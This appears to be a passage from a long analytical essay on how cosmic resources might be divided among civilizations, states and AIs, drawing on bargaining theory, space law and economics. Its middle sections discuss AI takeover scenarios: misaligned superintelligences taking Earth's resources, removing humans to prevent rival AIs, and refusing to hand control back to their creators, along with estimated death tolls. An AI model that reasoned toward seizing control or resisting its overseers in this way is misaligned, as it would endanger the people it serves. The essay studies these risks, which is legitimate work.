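| 1 billion light years | 1 in 19,000 | 1 million |
| 3 billion light years | 1 in 700 | 29 million |
| 10 billion light years | 1 in 19 | 1 billion |

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) try to estimate the spacing between expanding civilizations in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, which introduced the "grabby aliens" model. The model assumes that life must pass through several very unlikely steps to produce a civilization. The chance of completing them all rises steeply with time, and small stars can shine for trillions of years, so most civilizations should appear long after ours. They propose that we are early because expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for later ones.

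They use Earth's history to estimate the number of unlikely steps, and our current date to estimate how often expanding civilizations appear. Because we see no such civilizations, they infer that these expand very fast. Their results suggest that expanding civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Ord counts 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe, so each civilization would hold at most about 0.15 per cent of that number.

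Much of this depends on a sample of one. If planets around small, long-lived stars are mostly uninhabitable, we may not be early, and the main reason for expecting a deadline disappears. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that the supposedly unlikely steps may have been quite likely once Earth's environment allowed them. Very fast expansion would explain why we see no aliens, but so would their absence, in which case humanity's descendants may have the whole affectable universe to themselves.

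A civilization that expected neighbours would have a reason to head first for galaxies at about the typical distance between civilizations, where most of the gains from hurrying lie. Sandberg notes that nearby galaxies are likely to stay free for some time but are few, and that the most distant ones will probably have owners before the civilization's probes arrive.

All these models assume that whoever arrives first can keep what it finds. Hanson relies on the amount of resources needed to send an invasion between stars, while Olson assumes that invaders have no better technology than defenders. Sandberg points out that defenders could destroy their own resources rather than surrender them, so an invader that wanted only energy or matter would gain nothing. If capturing a developed star took few resources, arriving first would be worth much less, and racers would do better to save part of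 their energy for fighting.

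## Models of bargaining and conflict: trade, deterrence and war over resources

Racers that save energy for fighting may never need to fight. War uses up resources that both sides want, so both would do better to agree on roughly the division they expect a war to produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders would fight when a settlement could leave both sides better off. He wrote about states, but his reasoning applies to any agents that have goals and weigh risks, so it fits machines at least as well.

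### Why some agreement beats fighting

Suppose A and B dispute 100 units of energy. A would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and fighting would cost each side 10 units. On average, war leaves A with 50 units and B with 30, so both prefer any agreement that gives A between 50 and 70. If the whole prize counts as 1, p is A's chance of winning, and the costs of war are c_A and c_B, both sides prefer peace whenever A's share x satisfies

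p − c_A < x < p + c_B

The range of deals that both sides prefer to war is as wide as their two costs of fighting added together. Greater strength gets A better terms, but it doesn't remove the range. Fearon therefore rejects the common explanation that states fight when they expect to gain more than they lose, because a state may expect to gain from war, as A does here, and still do better with a deal.

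The result assumes that nobody enjoys fighting, that nobody prefers a gamble to its average payoff, and that whoever decides on war bears the losses. Fearon thinks wars that leaders order and citizens suffer for are very important in practice, but he sets them aside to see whether rational states would fight even if their leaders bore the losses. He finds that such states could still fight if they have private information or can't trust each other's promises. They could also fight if the prize can't be divided, though he finds this explanation less convincing.

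Private information matters because a weak side gains by seeming strong. Suppose B must make A an offer without knowing whether A is strong and would win a war 80 per cent of the time, or weak and would win only 50 per cent. Each side still loses 10 units by fighting, so a strong A will accept nothing below 70 units, while a weak A will accept 40. If B offers 70, there is no war and B keeps 30. If B offers 40, a weak A accepts and B keeps 60, but a strong A fights, leaving B with an expected 10. The low offer gives B more on average if B thinks A is less than 60 per cent likely to be strong. A strong A can't prevent war by announcing its strength, since a weak A would make the same announcement.

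Superintelligent machines might find it easier to prove to each other what they can do. They could simulate a war together, or let each other inspect their software and weapons. But an inspection might teach the other side how to defeat a weapon, and it's hard to be sure that the inspected software is what actually controls the machine. Distance also makes verification harder, because an observer 100 light years away sees only what its rival had a century ago.

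### Promises that a growing power cannot make

Two sides with perfect information can still go to war if one of them is growing quickly. Suppose a region yields 100 units of energy a century for two centuries, the winner of a war gets everything from then on, and each side loses 10 units by fighting. A is growing, so B's chance of winning falls from 80 per cent today to 30 per cent next century. If B attacks now, it gets an average of 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 units. If B waits, A could give it all 100 units this century. But next century A could expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 units from a war and would not accept less, which leaves at most 40 for B. B would therefore get at most 140 units by waiting, so it attacks now.

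Both sides would prefer a deal to war if B got 160 units over the two centuries and A got 40, because A expects only 30 from fighting. But A would have no reason to keep the deal once it was strong. If B's chance of winning fell only to 50 per cent, B could get up to 60 units next century and peace would be possible. Powell (2006) traces several apparently different causes of war to this problem of large, rapid shifts in power.

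A machine economy that doubled every few months could shift the balance of power faster than anything in human history. The danger of preventive war therefore seems greatest early on, when a lead of one year might be decisive. That danger should fall once everyone has the same mature technology and most resources have owners.

AIs might also be able to commit to agreements in ways that states can't. Two AIs could jointly design a third, check every part of it, and give it control of the weapons that enforce their agreement. The third AI would then be a singleton for the purposes of that agreement. Nobody knows whether the two could check the design reliably if each were trying to hide a trick in it. If they could, the commitment problem, the most stubborn of Fearon's obstacles, would largely disappear.

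Indivisible prizes are a smaller worry. Fearon's example is which prince should sit on the throne of Spain, and even there the loser could accept compensation. Energy and matter are much easier to divide. If only one of A and B could own the prize, they could draw lots, with A's chance set at 60 per cent. On average this would give them 60 and 40, compared with 50 and 30 from war. But the loser would have to accept the result, so the problem of keeping promises returns. Goals can be harder to divide than resources. If A wants B's kind of mind to exist nowhere in the universe, no division of the energy will satisfy both.

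### What an armed peace wastes

Rivals who never fight may still spend a great deal on weapons. Economists study this with contest models, usually in a form that goes back to Gordon Tullock, where each side's share of the prize equals its share of total spending. Wei Dai's game about burning galaxies has the same form, and its result holds for a prize of any value V. Two equal rivals each do best to spend V/4, so together they spend half the prize's value on weapons. With n equal rivals, each spends (n − 1)V/n².

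| Number of equal rivals | Spending by each | Total waste | Average net gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 per cent of the prize | 50 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 3 | 22 per cent | 67 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 10 | 9 per cent | 90 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 100 | 1 per cent | 99 per cent | 0.01 per cent |

The waste depends heavily on how much a lead in spending matters. A more general version of the model replaces x and y in the shares with x^m and y^m. Two equal rivals then spend mV/4 each, or mV/2 in total. If defence is so strong that outspending a rival brings little, m might be 0.2, and only a tenth of the prize is lost. If a small lead is nearly decisive and m is 2, the whole prize is lost. Nobody has a good estimate of m for mature technology.

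Rivals can have a reason to go to war when keeping the peace requires heavy arming. Suppose two equal rivals split 100 units of resources evenly each century and each uses 25 on arms. Each keeps 25 a century, or 250 over ten centuries. If a war used up 100 units from each side but left the winner with no one to arm against, each would have an even chance of getting 1,000 units over the same period, or 400 on average after subtracting the 100 used in the war. Disarmament would give each side 500, provided that each could verify the other's disarmament.

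### Modest and unlimited wants

How much two rivals gain from a settlement depends on what they want. Suppose two equally strong agents compete for a billion units of resources. One has a satiable goal that needs only one unit, and the other has an insatiable goal that can use them all. If the insatiable agent would lose 100 million units by going to war, it expects a net 400 million from fighting. If they settle, it gets 999,999,999, and the satiable agent gets its one unit for certain instead of having a 50% chance of it.

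The settlement could still fail afterwards. If the satiable agent gives up everything except its one unit, it may be unable to defend it. It should therefore keep enough weapons that an attacker would lose more than the unit is worth, but those weapons may take more resources than the goal itself.

Two agents with insatiable goals have much less to gain from bargaining. If each values every unit equally and wants to use it for something the other considers worthless, any unit one gains is a unit the other loses. Both can benefit only by avoiding the losses of war. If fighting would use up resources worth 10 per cent of the prize on each side, avoiding it saves them 20 per cent in total. If it would use up only 0.1 per cent on each side, they save 0.2 per cent. There is still an agreement that both would prefer to war in the second case, but a small mistake about the other's strength would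 be enough to prevent them from reaching it.

Diminishing returns make peace easier even for agents who always want more. Suppose two rivals with logarithmic utility could fight a war over 1,000 units that would leave the loser with one. Even if fighting used up no resources and each side were equally likely to win, both would prefer any certain share above about 32 units, the square root of 1,000. They could therefore agree on any split from 32 and 968 to 968 and 32. If both had linear utility, only an equal split would leave neither worse off than fighting the same war.

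Vallstrom (2024) argues in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* that diminishing returns on resources would make superintelligent AIs cooperative and leave them with little reason to settle whole galaxies. The human evidence he cites is mixed. In experiments where one person proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, people refuse unfair offers less often when the sums are larger. But some of the same studies find that proposers offer a smaller share as the sum grows. His argument also assumes that returns diminish for every agent that matters, but they don't for a lineage that keeps copying itself or for anyone who values each extra mind as much as the last.

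### Moral trade and threats

Agents with insatiable goals can gain more from trade than the resources they save by avoiding war, if they want different things. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "moral trade" to mean exchanges made possible by different moral views. For example, someone who cares most about animals might give to a poverty charity if someone who cares most about poverty promises to stop eating meat, and both would think the exchange made the world better.

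The same could happen with galaxies. Suppose two groups own 50 each. One wants to build computers and can use any galaxy equally well. The other wants to leave galaxies in their natural state. It values an ordinary galaxy at one point and each of ten especially beautiful ones at ten points. Each group starts with five of the ten. If the computer builders swap their five for 15 ordinary galaxies, they have 60 galaxies to build in instead of 50, and the preservers' total rises from 95 points to 130.

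The same matter can sometimes serve different goals. If one group wanted happy minds and another wanted minds that think deeply, minds of a mixed design might be 90 per cent as good as the ideal on each view. Using the mixed design everywhere would give each group 90 per cent of the value it could get from controlling all the resources, compared with 50 per cent if they divided the resources equally and each built its own ideal. No one knows how often such mixtures exist, but they are least likely between agents whose goals are narrow and exact.

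In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider how humanity might reach a nearly ideal future. They compare that future to a small, distant island, which a ship might reach because the whole crew steers the right way, or which some of the crew could reach in smaller boats. They think the most likely route is one where only some people converge on the right moral view, or care enough to act on it, and those people get much of what they want through trade or compromise.

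Threats could ruin bargaining over resources. An agent that learns what others most want to avoid can demand resources in exchange for not doing it. Suppose A could use one unit of resources to create something that B would give up 40 units to prevent. A has no interest in the thing itself, but B may give in, and A then has reason to look for more things that B hates. B could adopt a policy of never giving in to threats, which removes A's motive if A believes it. If A doesn't believe it and carries out the threat to protect its reputation, both lose.

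Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that threats that are carried out could destroy much of the future's value or even make it worse than nothing, and that preventing them might be quite hard. It adds that trade could also fail if power is too concentrated for anyone else to have a say, or if a majority bans what a minority considers the highest good. A present-day analogy is that most rich countries have criminalized MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might consider the best goods to buy.

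Peaceful bargaining can still be harmful if it involves threats. Rivals could divide all the available energy without fighting and still use some of their share to produce, or credibly prepare to produce, outcomes the others dread.

### Whether the strong would spare the weak

In Fearon's range, B can get a share of up to c_A even if it has no chance of winning, because A saves that much by not fighting. But if a superintelligence could defeat humanity at almost no loss to itself, c_A would be close to zero, and so would the share humanity could get this way.

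Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) rejects the claim, made by some optimists and similar to Tipler's, that bargaining would be unnecessary because the solar system is so large that superintelligent machines would leave Earth alone. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. Leaving a gap in a Dyson swarm for that sunlight would be like Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, giving a stranger $77. The machines could easily spare the sunlight, just as Arnault could easily afford the gift, but that wouldn't give them a reason to do so.

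Yudkowsky grants that an AI that cared about humanity could look after it with a small share of its energy, since human bodies need so little power. He denies only that abundance could substitute for caring. He also thinks companies wouldn't stop at building AIs that might be content with less than all the sunlight. In his example, if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would call it a failure and build another.

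One argument that humans could pay for the sunlight through trade relies on David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, specializing and trading cuts Freedonia's work from 26 hours to 25 and Sylvania's from 50 to 45.

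The law rests on the assumption that the workers stay alive. Suppose it takes 10 units of energy a day to keep a person fed and sheltered, and that person does work which a machine could do with 2. An AI would give up to 2 units for the work, so trade is still possible, but the person can't live on 2 units. An AI that owned the 10 units would lose 8 a day by spending them on the worker. If the worker owned them, an AI that could seize them at little loss to itself would gain more by doing so than by trading. Yudkowsky's historical example is the horse, which could still pull a cart after cars arrived, but whose work was often worth less than its hay.

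This argument is sound and shows that comparative advantage can't protect people whose upkeep costs more than their work is worth. It does not settle whether they might own something besides their labor, or whether anyone with power might want them alive.

### A billionth of the resources

The best-known reply to Yudkowsky's side of the dispute is that an AI would need to care about humans only slightly to spare them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made it in a comment on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* The post argues, as Soares's paper with Benson-Tilsen did, that an indifferent AI would take Earth's resources too, and adds that it might remove humans to stop them building a rival. Christiano answered that killing everyone would gain an AI perhaps a billionth to a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and people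 spend far more than that on preserving nature, honouring gods that most of them don't believe in, and treating fictional characters well. Christiano thinks many plausible minds would care at least that much about the civilization that made them.

Sparing humans would mainly delay an AI's expansion, because the fastest industrial expansion would wreck Earth's climate. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month. By Ord's figures, a month's delay would lose about one in 60 billion of the reachable galaxies. Greenblatt adds that an AI with no concern for humans might still spare them because others would give it something in return. Those others could be aliens it meets later, or distant agents it never contacts but could reach an understanding with by predicting what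 they would do.

Soares doubts that an AI would care about humans even slightly, because he thinks getting it to do so is almost as hard as getting it to share human values in full. Caring slightly about something similar to humans might not help them either, if the AI preferred to build an improved version. There are also far more than a billion possible uses for a billionth of the universe, so an AI that set aside a small share of its resources for miscellaneous good causes might not include humans among them. Christiano replies that humans aren't a random cause, because any AI they build will have learned from them and dealt with them.

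Neither side has evidence about how a superintelligence would feel about its makers. Greenblatt estimates an 85 per cent chance, roughly, that it would care about them at least slightly or be compensated by outsiders for sparing them, and about a 20 per cent chance that this wouldn't be enough to keep people alive. Including deaths from the takeover itself and other causes, he guesses that if misaligned AIs seized power, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative.

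Christiano and Greenblatt agree that AIs as a group would lose almost nothing from a month's delay, but that one AI could lose a great deal if a rival used the month to get ahead. This exception matters more here than the percentages. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover. The safety of weak parties may therefore depend more on whether the strong have settled their own disputes than on how much the strong want.

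### Property that protects the strong too

Guive Assadi proposes a different kind of protection for the weak in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview on the AXRP podcast. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. Assadi would let AIs with lasting goals earn wages and own land, shares and anything else people can. The AIs would then depend on secure property rights themselves, and robbing humans would put those rights at risk. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have made a related proposal in which AIs still want to hire people. Assadi's version works even if no human does anything useful, so the failure of comparative advantage doesn't undermine it.

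Assadi's main example is Alaska. The other 49 states have enough votes to amend the constitution and take all the property there, worth roughly a trillion dollars, and they could win any war over it. Assadi says they leave it alone because everyone else would wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. He also points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, though the country was also in a civil war, so the confiscations can't account for all of the decline.

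Assadi argues that AIs would have the same worry if they expected to become obsolete. If weak, medium and strong AIs together did all the work, the weak AIs would oppose taking humans' property on the grounds that humans are useless, because they would see that they may soon be useless too and the precedent could then apply to them.

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, isn't convinced that the precedent would spread. Alaskans resemble other Americans, but humans who produce nothing may not resemble AIs in any way that matters, so the AIs could take from those who do no work and leave everyone else alone. Assadi replies that a weak AI that had saved for years would become one of those who do no work as soon as its skills went out of date. Filan suggests AIs might avoid this by upgrading themselves, which would be harder for people.

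The argument is strongest while AIs keep improving and none of them knows which will fall behind. It would weaken once technology stopped advancing, because no successor could surpass a machine already at the limits of physics. It does not apply to a singleton, which does not need anyone else to trust its property laws.

Simon Lermen, who writes about AI risk, disputes the expectation that human property would survive superintelligence. He asks readers to imagine being a machine that could either keep the universe and do whatever it likes with it, or hand it over to its less capable human creators, obey them, and perhaps be replaced later. Few would hand it over. The machine would give up more than the AIs in Assadi's scenario, which have wealth of their own and need only leave other people's alone. But this difference shrinks as humans own more. AIs might tolerate humans owning a billionth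 of all resources in order to keep everyone's investments safe. If humans owned half the galaxy, AIs could gain enough by taking it to accept a serious financial panic.

### Attack and defence between the stars

Distance affects all of these bargains. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that people who settled space would split into many species with different minds, cultures and religions, and live in constant fear of one another even when they weren't at war. Torres drew on Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a common ruler are always in a state of war. In Fearon's terms, however, the lack of a ruler explains why nothing stops a settlement from attacking its neighbour, but not why the two couldn't find a bargain that both preferred to fighting.

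In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković replies to Torres, who had mentioned weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that tearing the Milky Way's stars apart would take at least ten million years and about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy from converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns. He also expects minds that no longer evolve by natural selection to leave territorial aggression behind. That expectation is less persuasive, because agents can have reasons to compete for energy without inheriting aggression, and lineages of digital minds might undergo selection of their own.

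Ćirković makes a better case against plunder. Like Hanson, he thinks distance strongly favours defenders, and like Sandberg, he notes that defenders could destroy whatever the invaders came for. He adds that even if settlers had claimed 99 per cent of the Milky Way's stars, billions would remain undefended. This last point holds only until settlers run out of unclaimed stars, which they eventually would if a cosmic event horizon limited their reach. Ćirković asks readers to treat his remarks on interstellar war with caution, since nobody has seriously studied its strategy.

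Destroying a rival is much easier than robbing it. A one-tonne projectile at 99 per cent of the speed of light carries about 5.5 × 10²⁰ joules, roughly the energy the whole Earth receives from the Sun in an hour. Fired from ten light years away, it would arrive about 37 days after the light from its launch, giving the target little warning. A planet couldn't dodge it, though a swarm of small habitats could survive many hits. An agent that feared attack itself, or that hated what its neighbour was doing, might think such a strike worthwhile.

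Retaliation could deter an attacker, but only one that cared about the distant future. Between settlements 1,000 light years apart, the reply to an attack would arrive about 2,000 years after the attacker fired. An agent that discounted the future by 1 per cent a year would give that punishment about two-billionths of the weight given by an agent that cared equally about all times. The attacker might also hope to avoid being identified. Patient agents with scattered homes and good telescopes therefore have the best prospects of a stable peace. They would have most reason to reach agreements before they spread out, while they can still check on one another within hours.

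## Law, scenarios and moral argument: how the resources might be divided

Groups that wanted to agree on shares before spreading out would have some law to start from. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no country can take ownership of any part of space by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". All countries are free to explore and use space, but they must supervise what their companies do there. The treaty has no rule about mining, and its drafters had no reason to consider a swarm of collectors around the Sun.

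### What the law allows

The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 lets American citizens own and sell what they extract from an asteroid or the Moon, but it disclaims American sovereignty over either. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Supporters compare space to the high seas, which nobody owns, although fishers own their catch.

The Artemis Accords, principles that the United States and seven other countries launched in 2020, also hold that extraction is not in itself national appropriation. NASA welcomed the 77th signatory in October 2026 (NASA, 2026), shortly after reporting that nearly two-thirds of the countries that signed the 1967 treaty had also signed the Accords. But SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* notes that the Accords cover only governments' civil activities, not companies or national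 security.

The comparison with fishing fails when extraction takes everything. Fishing leaves the sea in place, but the machines in *Eternity in six hours* would take Mercury apart, and their owner would own all of its material without ever having claimed the planet. Russia has criticized the national mining laws, and some lawyers think the 1967 treaty already forbids commercial extraction. The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further by declaring the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

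The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) is trying to write common principles. Its working group produced the *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025) in March 2025. At that spring's session, countries broadly agreed that nobody may appropriate space, but progress was modest, according to Open Lunar's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025). The hard question of whether extraction inherently counts as national appropriation was still open in October, and Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) lists the clause on it among those without a "common understanding". In 2026 the group ordered a consolidated draft for September and aimed for consensus by 2027, according to COPUOS's *Outer Space* (2026). Even if countries reach consensus, the principles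 may not be binding, because COPUOS's draft preamble contains bracketed wording under which they create no legal obligations.

These efforts concern minerals and ice, and barely address large-scale solar collection. The 2015 act covers nonliving resources such as water and minerals, and nobody has tested whether sunlight counts. Anyone may put a solar panel in orbit around the Sun, as NASA did with the Parker Solar Probe, and no rule limits how many. Yet a swarm close to the Sun that caught a tenth of the light in every direction would leave Earth and everyone else farther out with nine-tenths. The 1967 treaty requires countries to consult one another before activities that might cause harmful interference, but it gives nobody a right to any particular amount of light. A court could decide that a complete swarm amounted to appropriation "by means of use", but by then the swarm's owner might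 have little reason to obey.

Countries have already divided one crowded part of space without anyone owning it. Satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, stay over the same spot on Earth. The International Telecommunication Union coordinates many of their positions and radio frequencies in the order that countries apply, but it also reserves some capacity for every country, including those with no satellites. This works partly because a satellite operator needs permission to serve customers on the ground. Withholding that permission would not constrain an energy collector that powered machines in space, because it would need no customers on Earth.

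### Who might get there first

Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, describes three stages at which one actor could gain lasting control. The actor could take control of Earth through superintelligence or self-replicating machines, of the Solar System through a Dyson swarm, or of the galaxy by settling it fastest. He guesses that the first stage will decide about 70 per cent of the long-term future and the second about 30 per cent. Hardly anything would be left for the third to decide, because whoever controlled the Sun's energy could stop others from leaving the Solar System.

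In Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm plan, which Stone uses, 99 per cent of the material arrives in the last 4 of 31 years. In his version of the model, a first mover's collecting area grows 80-fold in four years, so a rival that noticed a $500 million project four years late would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. He also shows a first mover with about five times its rival's energy near the end of construction.

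These figures follow from ordinary doubling. If collectors double every d years and one side starts L years earlier with the same equipment, its lead is

lead = 2^(L/d)

A swarm that grows 80-fold in four years doubles about every seven and a half months, so a fivefold lead requires a head start of about 17 months. The table gives the leader's share of the sunlight when the two swarms together have used it all.

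| Head start | Doubling every month | Doubling every 7.5 months | Doubling every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 67 per cent | 52 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 1 year | 99.98 per cent | 75 per cent | 53 per cent |
| 5 years | practically all | 99.6 per cent | 67 per cent |

One of Stone's ratios does not hold up, though his argument doesn't depend on it. He writes that a thousandth of a Dyson swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth. A thousandth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²³ watts, which is about 19 billion times humanity's power use, or about 2 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. He is right that a swarm one-thousandth complete is at least 80 per cent of the way through its construction time, since the remaining ten doublings would take about six of the 31 years.

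Readers raised more serious objections. One asked why construction should take more than 20 years, since machines that doubled every month could grow from a billion kilograms to the mass of Mercury in about four years. Stone conceded that his range was subjective. The same reader doubted that anyone would get a large head start, because anyone with self-replicating industry would start expanding it at once, on Earth as well as in space. Stone replied that a weaker country might still overtake the others by investing heavily in space while they built up their economies on Earth.

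Another reader thought that growth on Earth might settle the contest before space mattered. Humanity's present power use would have to double 44 times to match the Sun's whole output, and Earth has room for 13 of those doublings. A third reader compared today's space industry to a medieval blacksmith looking at a modern battery factory, and doubted that anyone could close the gap in secret. This is a good objection to a hidden swarm, but a weaker one to a swarm built openly that others fail to stop. Stone himself gives a hidden swarm only about a 20 per cent chance of working, and then not for long.

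William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a similar argument from history in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Russia used a temporary military advantage to increase its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and it still holds most of that land after several changes of regime. A country or company that took the resources of the Solar System first could come to dominate the others without fighting them or even making them poorer. MacAskill and Moorhouse want clear international law before that happens, because other countries would be more likely to act against an obvious violation while they still could.

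### Outgrowing everyone else

Tom Davidson asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether a country could reach this position through economic growth alone. Today a big economy and a small one can grow at the same percentage rate for decades, so their relative sizes stay the same. If AI let countries turn output directly into more workers, a bigger economy might grow faster. Davidson illustrates this with

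Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 per cent of world output and the rest of the world with 40. By the time the bloc's output has grown 100-fold, the rest of the world's has grown only about threefold, and the bloc has 98 per cent. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period.

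The leader must start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. It must also manage without foreign suppliers, or use the threat of doing so to bargain with them. Davidson thinks a leader might accept a few weeks or months of slower growth in exchange for permanent dominance.

He is less sure that a leader could stop others from copying its technology. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping to build robots abroad, which would then build more robots there. A leader would need a large, disciplined effort to prevent this. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* disagrees, arguing that leaks and spying would fall sharply once no human held the important secrets. In that case, even a small country with a long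 enough head start might succeed if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

The leader's partners would also have reason to hesitate. If 51 equal members of a group of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of those 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology, or a single government ruling the whole bloc, could remove that worry.

Space matters to Davidson's argument because an economic lead would otherwise fade once the leader reached the limits of technology and the others caught up. If the leader had taken 90 per cent of the Solar System while it had 90 per cent of world output, it would keep the larger share. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of output could take more than 60 per cent of the sunlight. According to the table above, that depends on whether the country also starts earlier and whether the others let it finish.

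### Why patience might win

Private investors could also end up with most of the resources. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow unless governments redistribute a great deal, because rich people save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel say they think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Extra hammers are of little use without workers to use them, so accumulating capital has lowered returns and raised wages. Robots that need no workers would remove this check on inequality.

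Nearly all income would then come from investments, and the people patient enough to reinvest the most would pull ahead, like the utilitarian savers in Trammell's earlier example. Faster growth would make this happen sooner. Suppose a family with a thousandth of all wealth saves 95 per cent of its income while everyone else saves 80 per cent. If investments earn 5 per cent a year, the family will own half of everything after about 960 years. With returns of 20 per cent it takes about 270 years, and with returns of 100 per cent about 86.

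Patient investors would also need the right attitude to risk. An investor who stakes everything on one good bet after another will eventually lose it all, and one who never takes risks will fall behind. The Kelly rule gives the stake that maximizes the long-run growth rate of wealth. On an even-money bet with a 60 per cent chance of winning, that stake is 20 per cent of the investor's wealth. If everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, people who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

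The very rich can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers. The share of American corporate capital in private firms rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent in 2025. Trusts and AI managers could also stop heirs from spending a family fortune. Trammell and Patel conclude that the future would belong to those who were richest when full automation arrived, provided they saved almost everything and bound their heirs to do the same.

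They recommend a progressive tax on capital. It would have to be global, because robot factories could move to low-tax countries, international waters or space. A tax on natural resources has two advantages over this. Landowners can't move their land abroad, and taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it. But the tax can't take more than the resource earns, or nobody would want to own it. Natural resources now earn about 5 per cent of world income, so a tax that took all of those earnings would raise only about $700 a year for each person alive.

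That objection applies mainly to the transition. Trammell and Patel expect the share of income going to resource owners to rise towards 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories fill the world, as it would if other inputs were poor substitutes for resources. A tax on sunlight, orbits and ore could then redistribute almost all income, provided a government could still collect it from owners who had become immensely powerful.

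### Two replies

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but thinks the premises describe an impossible world. In *Dos Capital*, he lists the assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated: humans stay alive, keep control and remain the main owners of capital, and everyone respects property at any scale, up to whole galaxies. If AIs could own property, the most patient and skilful investors would be AIs. The weakest point in the investors' story is the assumption that AIs would respect human property, which the interest calculations can't support.

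Zvi also asks how anyone would tax a galaxy. A demand sent to Andromeda would take about 2.5 million years to arrive, and any payment in energy or matter would take at least as long to come back. Redistribution is far easier within one solar system, before owners move away.

He would gladly accept other people owning galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth and ageing had ended. Patel considers such gaps in wealth hard to justify even if everyone is rich. Zvi mainly worries that great wealth becomes power over other people.

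Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tells well-off people in Silicon Valley to stop worrying about joining a "permanent underclass". In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he points out that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged a tenth of his wealth to charity. He jokes that even if a few oligarchs took everything, the worst case would be owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

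According to *Open Thread 415*, if the economy grows 100-fold, redistributing 1 per cent of it would provide as much as the whole economy does today. If it grows a millionfold, 0.0001 per cent would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2 per cent of income through charity and 25 per cent through government. Someone with $25,000 in shares would have $2.5 million after 100-fold growth.

This argument is persuasive about poverty if people with power want to share, but $2.5 million would buy less than 100 times as much energy if the price of energy had also risen. The argument also concerns how much people have, whereas Davidson and Stone worry about who decides. Alexander agrees that oligarchy and the gradual loss of human control are serious dangers, but he doesn't think an individual can escape them by getting somewhat richer first.

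### Whether justice would still have a purpose

David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) that people have rules of property because the rules are useful. If nature had given everyone more than they could want, nobody would have thought of "the cautious, jealous virtue of justice". He argued that the rules also lose their force in desperate shortage, as when survivors of a shipwreck grab whatever will keep them alive.

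John Rawls built on this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that questions of justice arise when people with different aims make conflicting claims on resources under "moderate scarcity", where there is enough for cooperation to work but not so much that it is unnecessary.

A rich civilization could be in Rawls's condition even if none of its members were poor. In the example with 100 units of energy, A and B have all they want, but C could use every unit they keep. Hume's abundance requires that nobody be like C. However, it isn't obvious that C's appetite gives it a strong moral claim. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that it matters morally that everyone has enough, not that everyone has the same. On his view, making sure that A got its 10 units and B its 20 would be much more urgent than dividing the other 70. The 70 units would still matter because whoever held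 them could take the 30 from A and B.

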